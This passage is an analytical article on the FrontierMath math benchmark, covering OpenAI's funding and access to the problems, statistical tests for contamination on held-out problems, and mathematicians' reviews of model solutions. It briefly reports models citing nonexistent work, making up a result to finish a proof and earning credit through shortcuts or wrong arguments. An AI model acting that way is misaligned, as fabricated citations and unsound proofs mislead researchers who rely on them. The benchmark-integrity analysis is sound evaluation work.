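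The contributors signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss problems by email or write them in online editors. According to the contractor who later complained, most contributors believed that only Epoch AI would hold the problems and run the tests. Press coverage of the launch gave much the same impression.

The November 2024 paper that introduced FrontierMath didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Under its contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI says it asked before the launch, but OpenAI gave permission only ahead of its announcement of o3 on December 20. About seven hours before OpenAI's livestream that day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the paper, which added a line thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly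 funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). OpenAI then announced that o3 had solved 25% of the problems. Epoch AI hadn't yet told the public that OpenAI owned those problems and had the solutions.

### The contractor's complaint and the replies

In January 2025, the contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that Epoch AI hadn't actively told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, even after December 20. The contractor also relayed a secondhand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation (checking models during development).

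Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in a reply on the forum. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reproduces much of his reply. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on them. He also pointed to a held-out set, unseen by OpenAI, that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities."

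Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, described the held-out set differently on Reddit. He wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it and would choose its problems at random from a larger batch of new ones. Epoch AI would then test o3 on them before OpenAI had seen any, and the test would be "airtight." Glazer believed OpenAI's score for o3, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run that test.

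In a clarification about five days later, Epoch AI described weaker terms. The held-out set would have 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalizing the set, so the safeguard was unfinished when Besiroglu described it in the present tense. Glazer's plan could still have worked if Epoch AI had tested o3 before giving OpenAI the statements, but Epoch AI didn't mention such a step in the clarification.

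Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on Twitter that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. He said it hadn't trained on the problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on data aimed at the benchmark. He also said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. The contractor then conceded that spreading the rumor about validation had been wrong if McAleese's account was true.

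### Who owns the problems and who can see them

OpenAI owns all 300 commissioned problems, including those whose solutions it can't see. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the questions or answers to anyone else. It therefore can't grant another developer the same access on its own.

Epoch AI has since published exact counts. In the table, held-out problems are those whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. The v1 figures are from early 2026, and the v2 figures are ranges calculated from the number of problems Epoch AI removed.

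| Set | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, v1 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4, v1 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| Tiers 1–3, v2 | 285 | 285 | 232–237 | 48–53 |
| Tier 4, v2 | 41 | 21–28 | 21–28 | 13–20 |

OpenAI had the solutions to 265 of the 338 private problems in v1, or 78%. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, for which Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of the held-out problems. Epoch AI had already reported the same split for Tier 4 in October 2025.

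It is unclear whether v2 changed the terms. On its page for the corrected Tier 4, Epoch AI describes OpenAI's access only as "a subset of the benchmark" and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement. The ranges in the table assume that Epoch AI removed faulty problems without moving others in or out of the held-out group. They don't show whether OpenAI has received the corrected solutions.

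The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, argued that withholding only the solutions offers no protection. If Epoch AI can pay mathematicians to solve a problem, OpenAI can pay others to solve it too, or pay the original author for the answer. Even at $10,000 per problem, ten times the top fee contributors reportedly received, OpenAI could buy solutions to all 53 held-out base-set problems for about half a million dollars.

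But OpenAI would have to set out to cheat. Withholding solutions still protects against the more ordinary problem of answers ending up in the training data by accident. Romer's objection also doesn't apply to the held-out part of Tier 4, at least until Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model on it. Testing a model normally means sending each problem to its developer's servers, so OpenAI, like any other developer, could in principle recover the problem statements from its logs. That would take a deliberate effort, and the logs wouldn't contain the official solutions.

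### Disclosure

Epoch AI has admitted that it handled disclosure badly, though OpenAI shares responsibility for the silence. Epoch AI did not publicly name its funder during the six weeks between the launch and the o3 announcement because OpenAI had not yet given permission. But the agreement did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told some of them, but not systematically, and did not name the company. Besiroglu said that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition of the contract.

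Some contributors might have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's involvement. Several people involved in the dispute worried that a good test would help OpenAI build more powerful models sooner, although contributors had meant to help the public see how far AI had come. Others pointed out that mathematicians may accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from OpenAI.

In a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, one mathematician who contributed to the project said it had been clear from the start, reading between the lines, that it had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. The mathematician drafted an email withdrawing from the project but didn't send it, and later thought that staying had been right. An attentive contributor could therefore work out who the sponsor was, but this doesn't mean that contributors knew the sponsor would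 own the problems.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview quoted by Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Marcus wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. The audience for the December announcement had good reason to want the same information, because OpenAI was reporting its own score on a test that it owned, and nobody outside the deal could check the result.

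Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part. It now states on the project's main page that OpenAI supports FrontierMath, and its reports of new records have included the figures for OpenAI's access. Besides OpenAI, Epoch AI's list of funders includes Google DeepMind, for the evaluation of DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath, and xAI, for model evaluations in 2025.

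Most of Epoch AI's money comes from grants and donations. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. Epoch AI says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. Its published score for the released o3 model is better evidence of independence than this policy, because it was less than half the score OpenAI had announced.

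OpenAI was also the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, presumably the review that led to v2. A company that pays to correct a test of its own models has a conflict of interest, but on the corrected Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points.

### What unequal access is worth

OpenAI can run most of FrontierMath as often as it likes, while its competitors depend on Epoch AI to test their models. Critics thought this access was valuable even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems.

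A developer can use FrontierMath to guide training without putting the problems in the training data. For example, it could train ten small models, each by a different method, test them all on FrontierMath, keep the method with the highest score and repeat the process, which researchers call hill climbing. A company that gets one score from Epoch AI for each finished model can't do this, because the scores come too late and too rarely to guide its work.

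*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* suggests that OpenAI could have used the problems in a more specialized way, to test a process reward model. This is a second model that grades the individual steps of a solution, and some reasoning systems may rely on one. Developers need hard problems with trustworthy solutions to check whether the grader works, and these are scarce. The post doesn't claim that OpenAI did this.

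Another commenter on the post thought the advantage was small, because OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems for validation, or hired mathematicians to write new ones, with a short delay. The post's author doubted that recycled training problems would work as well, but agreed that OpenAI could probably have commissioned its own set. This is convincing because the fees involved, a few hundred thousand dollars, are a small expense for any leading AI company. Competitors could have bought a similar set too.

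Other labs could not buy the test that everyone uses to compare models. FrontierMath may therefore have given OpenAI an edge on FrontierMath scores even if it was worth little to the company as a research tool.

The simplest form of that edge, picking whichever model scores best, is limited. On 180 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The best of ten equally good models would score about five points above their average by luck, and less if the models tended to solve the same problems. This is far too little to explain o3's jump from 2% to 25%.

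Many rounds of hill climbing could have a larger effect, because they would favor training methods suited to closed questions with exact answers. Models would gain real skill, but it might be a familiarity with the style of the problems that doesn't carry over to research. Held-out problems wouldn't show whether it carries over, because they have the same style.

Companies without OpenAI's access to the problems have reached similar scores, so that access isn't necessary to score well. Google DeepMind's co-mathematician set the highest Tier 4 score on v1, and Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 95.0% on v2. These results don't measure how much access helped OpenAI.

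Access to the problems also let OpenAI test an unreleased model privately in December 2024, with its own software and as much computing time as it wanted, and publish the result before Epoch AI could check it. Glazer later wrote that Epoch AI didn't know what OpenAI's higher scores for o3 and o3-mini meant.

OpenAI has less control over Tier 4 because it can't compute a score on the full private set without the held-out problems. Epoch AI got access to GPT-5.4 before its release and ran the evaluation itself.

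Because the problems are secret, outsiders can't look at the ones a model solved and judge whether the result is impressive. Glazer acknowledged that privacy made the improvements less legible to the public, and he wasn't sure it was worth the effort of explaining them indirectly. Publishing the problems would have given every developer the same access, but it would also have let the answers into everyone's training data.

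### Did OpenAI misuse its access?

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath or used it to choose between versions of a model. The only specific allegation was the secondhand report in the contractor's post, and the contractor backed away from it after McAleese denied it.

According to that denial, OpenAI fixed the training data, then chose a version, and then examined the results. OpenAI's records could confirm or refute that order. The timing is reasonably consistent with the denial, since OpenAI announced o3 only six weeks after the benchmark came out, although it may have received some problems before the launch. But the denial is still OpenAI's own account of its conduct, and no outsider has published a check of those records.

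Glazer thought that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. Romer replied that this reasoning applies to academic science, where being caught lying ends a career. In a technology market, he argued, a false claim only has to be believed until the company has an unbeatable lead. His argument is a good reason not to treat reputation as proof of honesty, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lied.

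Romer was certain that OpenAI would not let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. Epoch AI published its own results on April 18, 2025, as Crouse reported, and they were well below OpenAI's claim. Romer was partly right, because Epoch AI tested the released model rather than the version behind the December score.

The released o3 solved only about 10% of the problems, which is some evidence that it was not trained on the answers. A model that had memorized the solutions shouldn't have needed long reasoning to reproduce them. If the December version had memorized them, the released version would have had to lose them. The low score doesn't rule out that OpenAI used the benchmark to compare training methods.

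McAleese's statement also covers only o1 and o3. OpenAI had access to the problems for much longer while developing its later models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, so the argument from timing doesn't apply to them. For those models, the main protection Epoch AI cites is the verbal agreement, which Besiroglu described as a promise not to train on the materials. He didn't mention any limit on using them for repeated evaluation.

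Critics urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had complied, and developers often train on test data without noticing. Another participant thought a written agreement would still be worthwhile, because OpenAI would face a greater legal risk if a whistleblower later revealed a breach.

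## Scores on problems withheld from OpenAI

If a model learned FrontierMath problems in training, it should do better on the accessible problems, whose statements and solutions OpenAI has, than on the held-out ones. The comparison is cleaner on Tier 4 because OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions of the held-out problems there, but the base set has many more problems.

### The published splits

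Epoch AI has published separate results for three OpenAI models, all on v1. The earliest are from October 2025.

| Model | Set | Accessible problems solved | Held-out problems solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 |
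| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 |

A positive gap means the model did better on the accessible problems. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 Pro's results as percentages, and the table shows counts that fit them. GPT-5 Pro's row predates the January 2026 regrading, which credited the model with one more problem. Epoch AI didn't say which group that problem belongs to.

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI doesn't have. Memorized official solutions can't explain those successes, or the improvement from 5 held-out problems solved in two runs of GPT-5 Pro to 11 solved in a single run of GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting only held-out problems would raise GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 score from 31% to 50%, but with only 20 problems, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 30% to 70%.

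### Could the Tier 4 gaps be chance?

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, the 15 problems the model solved would be a random draw from all 48, of which 20 were held out. Such a draw would include $15\times 20/48=6.25$ held-out problems on average, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10.

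To get a hand with exactly $k$ marked cards, the dealer must draw $k$ of the 20 marked cards and $15-k$ of the 28 others. Dividing the number of such hands by the number of all possible hands gives the probability:

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{28}{15-k}}{\binom{48}{15}}.$$

For ten marked cards, this is

$$P(10)=\frac{184{,}756\times 98{,}280}{1{,}093{,}260{,}079{,}344}\approx 0.0166.$$

Hands with 11 to 15 marked cards are even more uneven and together add 0.0036, for a total of 0.0202. A two-sided test also counts results in the other direction that are no more likely than the one observed. Those are hands with zero, one or two marked cards, which add 0.0073. Hands with three don't count because they are more likely than hands with ten. The total, called the p-value, is 0.027, so luck alone would produce a split at least this unusual about 3% of the time.

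GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems, of which 11 were withheld, compared with the 7.5 expected on average by chance. The probability of 11 or more is 0.035, and the results at least as unlikely on the other side, four or fewer, add 0.033, giving a p-value of 0.068. Researchers commonly call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so GPT-5.2 Pro's gap is significant but GPT-5.4 Pro's isn't. For GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them withheld, the p-value is 0.25.

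Epoch AI rightly summed up GPT-5.2 Pro's result as "no evidence of over-fitting." Overfitting would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI could access, but the model scored higher on the held-out ones. That gap isn't a reliable finding, though, because it depends on very few problems. If one of the ten held-out problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved had instead been one OpenAI could access, the p-value would have been 0.12.

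GPT-5.4 Pro's result adds little independent evidence, because it solved nearly the same problems as GPT-5.2 Pro. Models had solved 18 Tier 4 problems before Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of those, so it must have solved at least 14 of the 15 that GPT-5.2 Pro solved.

Testing several models also makes it more likely that one of them will show a gap by luck. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of problems that ask for constructions, checked 12 models for contamination by comparing their scores on the original problems with their scores on versions that GPT-4o had reworded. One model, o1-mini, scored 4.0 points higher on the originals, with a margin of error of 3.6. That gap would be significant if only one model had been tested, but it is not significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With the four comparisons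 in the table above, the threshold would be 0.0125, and GPT-5.2 Pro's gap would not be significant either.

### The gap on Tiers 1–3

GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the held-out problems in the base set than on the rest, as overfitting would predict. It solved half of the 290 problems, so we would expect it to solve about 26.5 of the 53 held-out ones, and it solved 22. The same card calculation gives a p-value of a little over 0.2, so chance could easily account for the difference.

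However, the data don't rule out a sizable advantage from access. The 95% range for the gap runs from about 4 points in favor of the held-out problems to 25 points in favor of the accessible ones. If access caused the whole 10-point gap, it would account for about 25 of the model's 123 solutions to accessible problems. Without those solutions, the model's score on the base set would fall from 50% to 42%. That drop would matter when comparing two models with similar scores, but most of the score would remain.

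The held-out group is also a weaker control here, because OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems. It could run a model many times on a held-out problem, take the most common answer and train the model on it. Scores on the held-out problems would then rise as well, and the gap between the two groups would shrink even though the model had trained on the test.

If training on the official solutions had caused the gap on the base set, one would expect a similar gap on Tier 4, where OpenAI has the solutions to 28 problems. Instead, scores on Tier 4 are higher on the withheld problems. Chance and differences between the groups of problems explain these opposite gaps more easily than memorization does.

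### Were the groups equally hard?

The card calculation assumes that the held-out problems are as hard as the accessible ones, but Epoch AI didn't compare their difficulty when it reported these splits. If the held-out half of Tier 4 is easier, the scores could hide a real advantage on the accessible half. For example, if a model without access would solve 50% of the held-out problems but only 10% of the accessible ones, GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on the accessible problems could include some help from access.

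The base set could have the opposite problem. Glazer had planned to draw its held-out problems at random from a batch of new ones, which could be harder than the early problems or include a larger share from Tier 3.

Wrong answer keys could also have made the groups unequal. The 2026 audit corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, and most of those may have been accessible. Suppose 14 of the faulty problems were accessible and 5 were held-out, and no model could earn credit for any of them. GPT-5.4 Pro would then have solved 7 of 14 sound accessible problems (50%) and 11 of 15 sound held-out ones (73%). The remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

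Errors could explain the whole gap only if about 17 of the 19 faulty problems were accessible. If the errors were scattered at random, about 11 would be accessible, and the chance of 17 or more would be less than one in a thousand. Errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, unless Epoch AI put problems it trusted more in the held-out group.

Rewording avoids the question of equal difficulty because it compares each problem with another version of itself. A test on FrontierMath could also change the numbers or conditions, so that a memorized answer would be wrong. In one informal trial of this kind, GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the topologist Joel Hass, then solved a harder version that he suggested afterward.

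### Developers without access

A better test would compare OpenAI's models with models from developers that have no access to the problems. Let $A$ be a model's score on the accessible problems and $H$ its score on the held-out ones. The quantity of interest is

$$D=(A-H)_{\text{OpenAI}}-(A-H)_{\text{other}}.$$

If one group is easier, it should be easier for both models, so most of that difference should cancel. A clearly positive $D$ would suggest that OpenAI's access had helped. The cancellation works best when both models have middling scores, because a model near 0% or 100% can't score very differently on the two groups.

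All the published splits are for OpenAI models. But other reported results put some limits on the split for Google DeepMind's co-mathematician, which solved 23 Tier 4 problems on v1. According to Zheng and colleagues, it missed only two of the problems that other systems had solved. So it must have solved at least 9 of the 11 held-out problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved, and at least 5 of the 7 accessible ones.

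In the case most favorable to the accessible problems, the co-mathematician solved 14 of them (50%) and 9 of the held-out ones (45%). In every other case, it did better on the held-out problems, as OpenAI's models did. If the solutions whose group is unknown are divided in proportion to the problems available, it solved about 11 accessible problems (39%) and 12 held-out ones (60%). Google's gap would then be about −21 points, compared with −30 for GPT-5.4 Pro, and $D$ would be about −9.

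This estimate is very rough, since $D$ could be anywhere from −35 to +42 points. Still, it suggests that the held-out half of Tier 4 was easier for models in general, or had fewer errors, and that OpenAI's access explains little of the gap. Epoch AI could make the figure exact by publishing how many problems in each group the co-mathematician solved. The same counts for Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models would make the comparison much stronger.

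### Newer models and v2

Epoch AI's page for the corrected Tier 4 doesn't list separate results for accessible and held-out problems. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 private problems, so there is no gap between its scores on the two sets. GPT-6 Astra missed one, so its gap would be at most eight points in either direction, which would not be statistically significant.

Separate scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the held-out and accessible problems would be more informative. 量子位 reports an overall score of 83.0%, which corresponds to 34 of 41 problems solved and seven missed. Suppose 20 of the 41 are held-out. If about half of the misses were among them, the model's scores on the two groups would be similar. If all seven were, it solved 65% of the held-out problems and every accessible one, a split that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

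GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score does limit how much memorization could matter, because it includes all of the 13 to 20 held-out problems.

However, the audit may have made the held-out group slightly less secure. 量子位 reports that Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to screen the problems for errors before mathematicians checked them. If Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 the official solutions to held-out problems, OpenAI's logs could contain the solutions as well as the problem statements, though there is no evidence that OpenAI has looked for them.

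### What held-out problems can't detect

Even a perfectly matched held-out group would only reveal large-scale memorization. Suppose a model can really solve 30% of Tier 4 and has also memorized half of the 28 accessible problems. It would solve, on average, about 18 accessible problems and 6 held-out ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. If it had memorized only a fifth of the accessible problems, the expected gap would be about 14 percentage points, roughly one standard error, and the test would usually miss the memorization.

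Hill climbing on the benchmark is even harder to detect, because a training method that raises scores on the accessible problems would usually raise them on the held-out problems too. The gap between the two scores would reflect only the part of the gain that came from luck or was specific to the accessible problems.

The two groups may also share authors, since some mathematicians wrote more than one problem. Jay Pantone, for example, wrote at least two for Tier 4, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved both. If OpenAI has access to one of an author's problems but not another, a model trained on the accessible problem might learn a technique that also solves the withheld one.

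Familiarity with the style of problem would raise a model's scores on both the withheld problems and those OpenAI can access, so the two scores could be equal even if the model had learned little it could use outside this format.

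## What mathematicians found when they read the solutions

FrontierMath's grader checks only final answers, so evidence of how models reach them has to come from people who read the working. Because the problems are private, these readers are mostly the people who wrote them. Epoch AI publishes some of their comments, usually when a model sets a record or solves a problem for the first time.

### Comments from Tier 4 authors

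In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved a problem by Jonathan Novak that no other company's model had solved. Novak told Epoch AI that the approach was "identical to what I had in mind." He also said that the problem belonged to a fairly large class of limits from random matrix theory that can all be solved with essentially the same argument. Specialists use that argument routinely.

GPT-5 solved one of Jay Pantone's first two problems and GPT-5.1 solved the other. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved both. The solutions were valid, but Pantone told Epoch AI that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

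GPT-5.2, and then GPT-5.2 Pro, solved one of Ken Ono's problems. Ono's review of the solution was generally favorable, but he found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigor. Models get no credit for their explanations, so it is hard to tell whether the model had a complete argument and wrote it up carelessly or had a gap in its argument.

GPT-5.2 Pro's success on the harder version of Joel Hass's problem is evidence that it had not memorized the answer, but it could have used a shortcut that works on both versions. Dan Romik, who wrote another problem that the model solved, was impressed.

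GPT-5.4 Pro's new solution in March 2026 seems to have relied on a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. According to a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, the preprint let the model skip much of the intended work.

The warmest comment came from Bartosz Naskręcki, who had once called AI "a very advanced calculator." GPT-5.4 had solved the problem he had been developing for about 20 years, but only in one of 11 attempts. He wrote that the successful solution was "very nice, clean, and feels almost human," NDTV reports. He said he had gained a tool that understood his idea as well as the top experts in the field.

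Another author commented to Epoch AI on his own problem, which models fail because they assume a plausible claim without proving it. On most FrontierMath problems, skipping a proof this way saves work and still leads to the right answer.

### How a numerical shortcut can work

Pantone's problems are secret, so the details of the shortcuts are too. But a standard shortcut in his field, analytic combinatorics, is to compute many terms of a counting sequence and fit an equation to them.

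Take the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, which count, among other things, the ways to put brackets in a product. Use them as the coefficients of a power series, $C=1+x+2x^2+5x^3+\cdots$, and look for a relation of the form

$$a_0+a_1C+a_2C^2+a_3x+a_4xC+a_5xC^2=0.$$

Each power of $x$ gives one linear equation in the six unknown coefficients. Up to a constant factor, the only solution is

$$1-C+xC^2=0.$$

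With 100 terms of the sequence, a computer has 100 equations for six unknowns, so a false relation would almost certainly violate at least one of them. A solver can then use the relation to compute any later term and the sequence's growth rate without knowing why the relation holds.

Combinatorialists do this themselves and call it "guess and prove." On a FrontierMath problem, the model can stop after the guess. Epoch AI's ban on guessable answers works against patterns from three or four small cases, but a fit that dozens of spare equations confirm is much harder to exclude. Such a fit is strong evidence that the answer is right, but the model has skipped the explanation, which would usually be the main contribution of a research paper.

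### Grok 4 and Deep Think in 2025

Epoch AI also paid mathematicians to try Grok 4 and Deep Think on problems of their own. xAI commissioned the Grok 4 study and Google commissioned the Deep Think study, but Epoch AI kept editorial control of both. The models are now old, but the studies describe the models' work in more detail than the comments on Tier 4 do.

Grok 4, like the other models of the time, tended to use long calculations rather than ideas. In one problem from the 2025 AIME, the parabola $y=x^2-4$ is rotated by 60° around the origin, and the task is to find where it crosses the original parabola in the lower right quadrant. Models wrote out the equation of the rotated parabola, substituted, and solved an equation of degree four. A person might notice that the parabola is symmetric, so rotating it is the same as reflecting it in the line $y=-\sqrt3\,x$. The point must lie on that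 line, which leaves only the quadratic $x^2+\sqrt3\,x-4=0$ to solve.

Epoch AI called the longer method a "grind" but still considered it valid. Deep Think was the first model it had seen take a more conceptual approach to this problem. Google may have trained Deep Think on output from AlphaGeometry, a specialized system that doesn't use coordinates, which could explain the change. If so, the change might not extend beyond geometry.

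Greta Panova and Naskręcki tested Grok 4, and both admired its literature searches but distrusted its proofs. Naskręcki found its justifications "full of gaps" and warned that a convincing but false proof can seriously sidetrack a mathematician. On a problem from Panova's research, the model found formulas that even experts might not know, then miscalculated the final answer. That attempt would have earned no credit on FrontierMath, although the formulas might have been more useful to Panova than the answer.

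Paata Ivanisvili tried Deep Think on eight problems from his research. On six of them, it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the stated result. It was still good at identifying the real bottleneck in an argument. For one recently solved problem, it gave a plausible strategy and identified the key obstacle, though Ivanisvili doubted its ideas for overcoming that obstacle.

Romik gave Deep Think two challenge problems in the style of Tier 4. It solved the first by recognizing which known techniques applied and using them heuristically. It failed the second, which he thought required more original thinking. To his amazement, the older and weaker o3-mini had solved that problem. Epoch AI attributed Deep Think's FrontierMath score mainly to better knowledge and more precise calculation, but added that most human mathematical reasoning may be of this kind too.

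### The case against numerical answers

The early-2025 essay on the forum LessWrong that warned against reading too much into FrontierMath scores made the strongest case that familiarity with the style of problem matters. Its author argued that contests with numerical answers usually require quite different skills from proof-based contests and from a mathematician's job. If so, a model could become good at producing numerical answers without becoming good at the work mathematicians do.

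OpenAI had reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath. But in March 2025, experts graded proofs by o3-mini and five other models on the new problems of the USAMO, the US national math olympiad, and none scored above 5%.

The essay's author, a former IMO silver medalist, had also tried o3-mini on a Hungarian school competition. It solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones. One problem it always got wrong was whether a grasshopper jumping on the positive integers can land on each integer exactly once while also making a jump of every whole-number length exactly once.

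The grasshopper can cover every number and every jump length by repeating the same steps forever. Suppose it is at $p$, the smallest number it hasn't visited is $m$, and the smallest length it hasn't used is $d$. If $m=p+d$, it jumps straight to $m$. Otherwise, it jumps to a very large number $N$, then to $N+d$, then back to $m$. This covers both $m$ and $d$, and the two long jumps have lengths it has never used before. Five Hungarian students in eighth and ninth grade solved the problem.

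A commenter gave the same problem to a Gemini model, which answered that it was impossible and kept that answer even after being given the official solution. The answer relied on the assumption that the visited numbers must eventually fill nearly all of the range covered so far, but the grasshopper can leave huge gaps and fill them later. The Tier 4 author described the same kind of mistake, in which a model uses a plausible claim without trying to prove it.

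The replies to the essay weakened parts of its argument. One FrontierMath contributor considered the grasshopper problem easy and standard, and had written training material on the method. If o3-mini can fail a routine problem, its failures are weak evidence that it lacks creativity in particular. The essay's author had also doubted that extra reasoning time would help. Elliot Glazer reported that o3-mini caught its own errors in long transcripts, which the author called an interesting update. He still had no idea how good a mathematician a score of 32% implied.

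*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides newer evidence for the essay's side. In its benchmark, ProofGrid, models write and repair proofs in a simple logical notation, and a program checks every step. o4-mini, which had slightly outscored the average human team in the MIT competition, consistently finished in the bottom half of 24 models. On one proof-writing task it scored 6% and o3 scored 22%, even though o4-mini had the higher FrontierMath score.

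ProofGrid deliberately excludes mathematical knowledge, so it is about as far from research as FrontierMath is, but in the opposite direction. A low score on ProofGrid doesn't always mean a model lacked ideas, because Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often had a sound strategy for a proof but got individual steps wrong. Models also wrote inferences that they rejected as invalid when shown them in isolation.

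### How far later models closed the gap

Unreleased systems were the first to narrow the gap between answers and proofs. In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini had written rigorous IMO proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. In a parallel test by MathArena, an evaluation platform at ETH Zurich, five public models failed to produce one completely correct solution, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Epoch AI, however, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro received full marks on two of its four attempts at one problem.

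Epoch AI thought the gold medals were weak evidence of progress, because the five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do. Results from Google's public version of Deep Think support this caution. Besides the snail problem, it failed all ten attempts at a hard IMO problem about functions. In one attempt, it found the example needed for half of the solution, then made up a result to cover the other half.

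By March 2026 the essay's main example was out of date. GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on that year's USAMO, according to Enterprise DNA. Three AI models graded the answers, whereas human experts had done so in 2025, so the two years' scores aren't perfectly comparable, but the change in graders can hardly explain a rise from under 5%. In June, the best model got six or seven of First Proof's ten research problems right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

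In October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by a search much like the search for a FrontierMath answer. Most of the others required proving a general statement. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days, but despite these errors, the release showed that the leading models could write proofs and not only find numerical answers.

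This progress still doesn't show that practice on numerical answers improved the proofs. Hsu, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models were very good at easily verified tasks, such as problems with one correct number. Developers have since found ways to train on proofs too. Google used its AlphaProof system to generate training data for Deep Think. A model trained on both kinds of problem may have learned the two skills largely separately. To find out, a developer would have to train a model on numerical answers alone and test its proofs.

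### Which shortcuts a researcher could use

Mathematicians routinely look up and cite existing results, and FrontierMath's rules allow this. But the 2011 preprint suggests that the problem required less invention than its author believed, so solving it is better evidence of skill at searching and reading than of originality.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of someone who can answer some graph-coloring questions at a glance because they know that a graph with an odd cycle can't be colored with two colors. They consider such shortcuts invaluable in practice but misleading in a test of pure reasoning. FrontierMath is supposed to measure research ability, so knowledge of theorems should count.

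There is also a wide middle ground between copying a solution and inventing one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom distinguish between reproducing a solution from the literature and recombining known techniques, which can amount to legitimate research. Roman Sauer recognized this kind of recombination in OpenAI's October proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes one of his favorite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. It appeared in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. He called the solutions "deeply creative," though he knew exactly where the trick came from.

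Numerical experiments are also a legitimate way to find out what to prove. Pantone's shortcuts are therefore half of a research method, and the format lets a model leave out the other half, the proof. The format also makes the first half easier than it would be in research, because a test problem is guaranteed to have an exact answer of a stated type. A solver can keep looking until a neat pattern appears and then trust it, whereas a researcher with a new sequence doesn't know whether there is any pattern to find.

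The clearest case of exploiting the format is a right answer from a wrong argument. On the IMO's snail problem, Grok 4 and Deep Think both sometimes gave the correct answer, three, with a strategy that fails if two monsters are diagonally adjacent. A grader that checked only the number would have given them full credit. FrontierMath's large answers make it much less likely that a wrong argument will produce the right answer by luck, but a model can still get credit by guessing a correct formula.

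### How typical the published cases are

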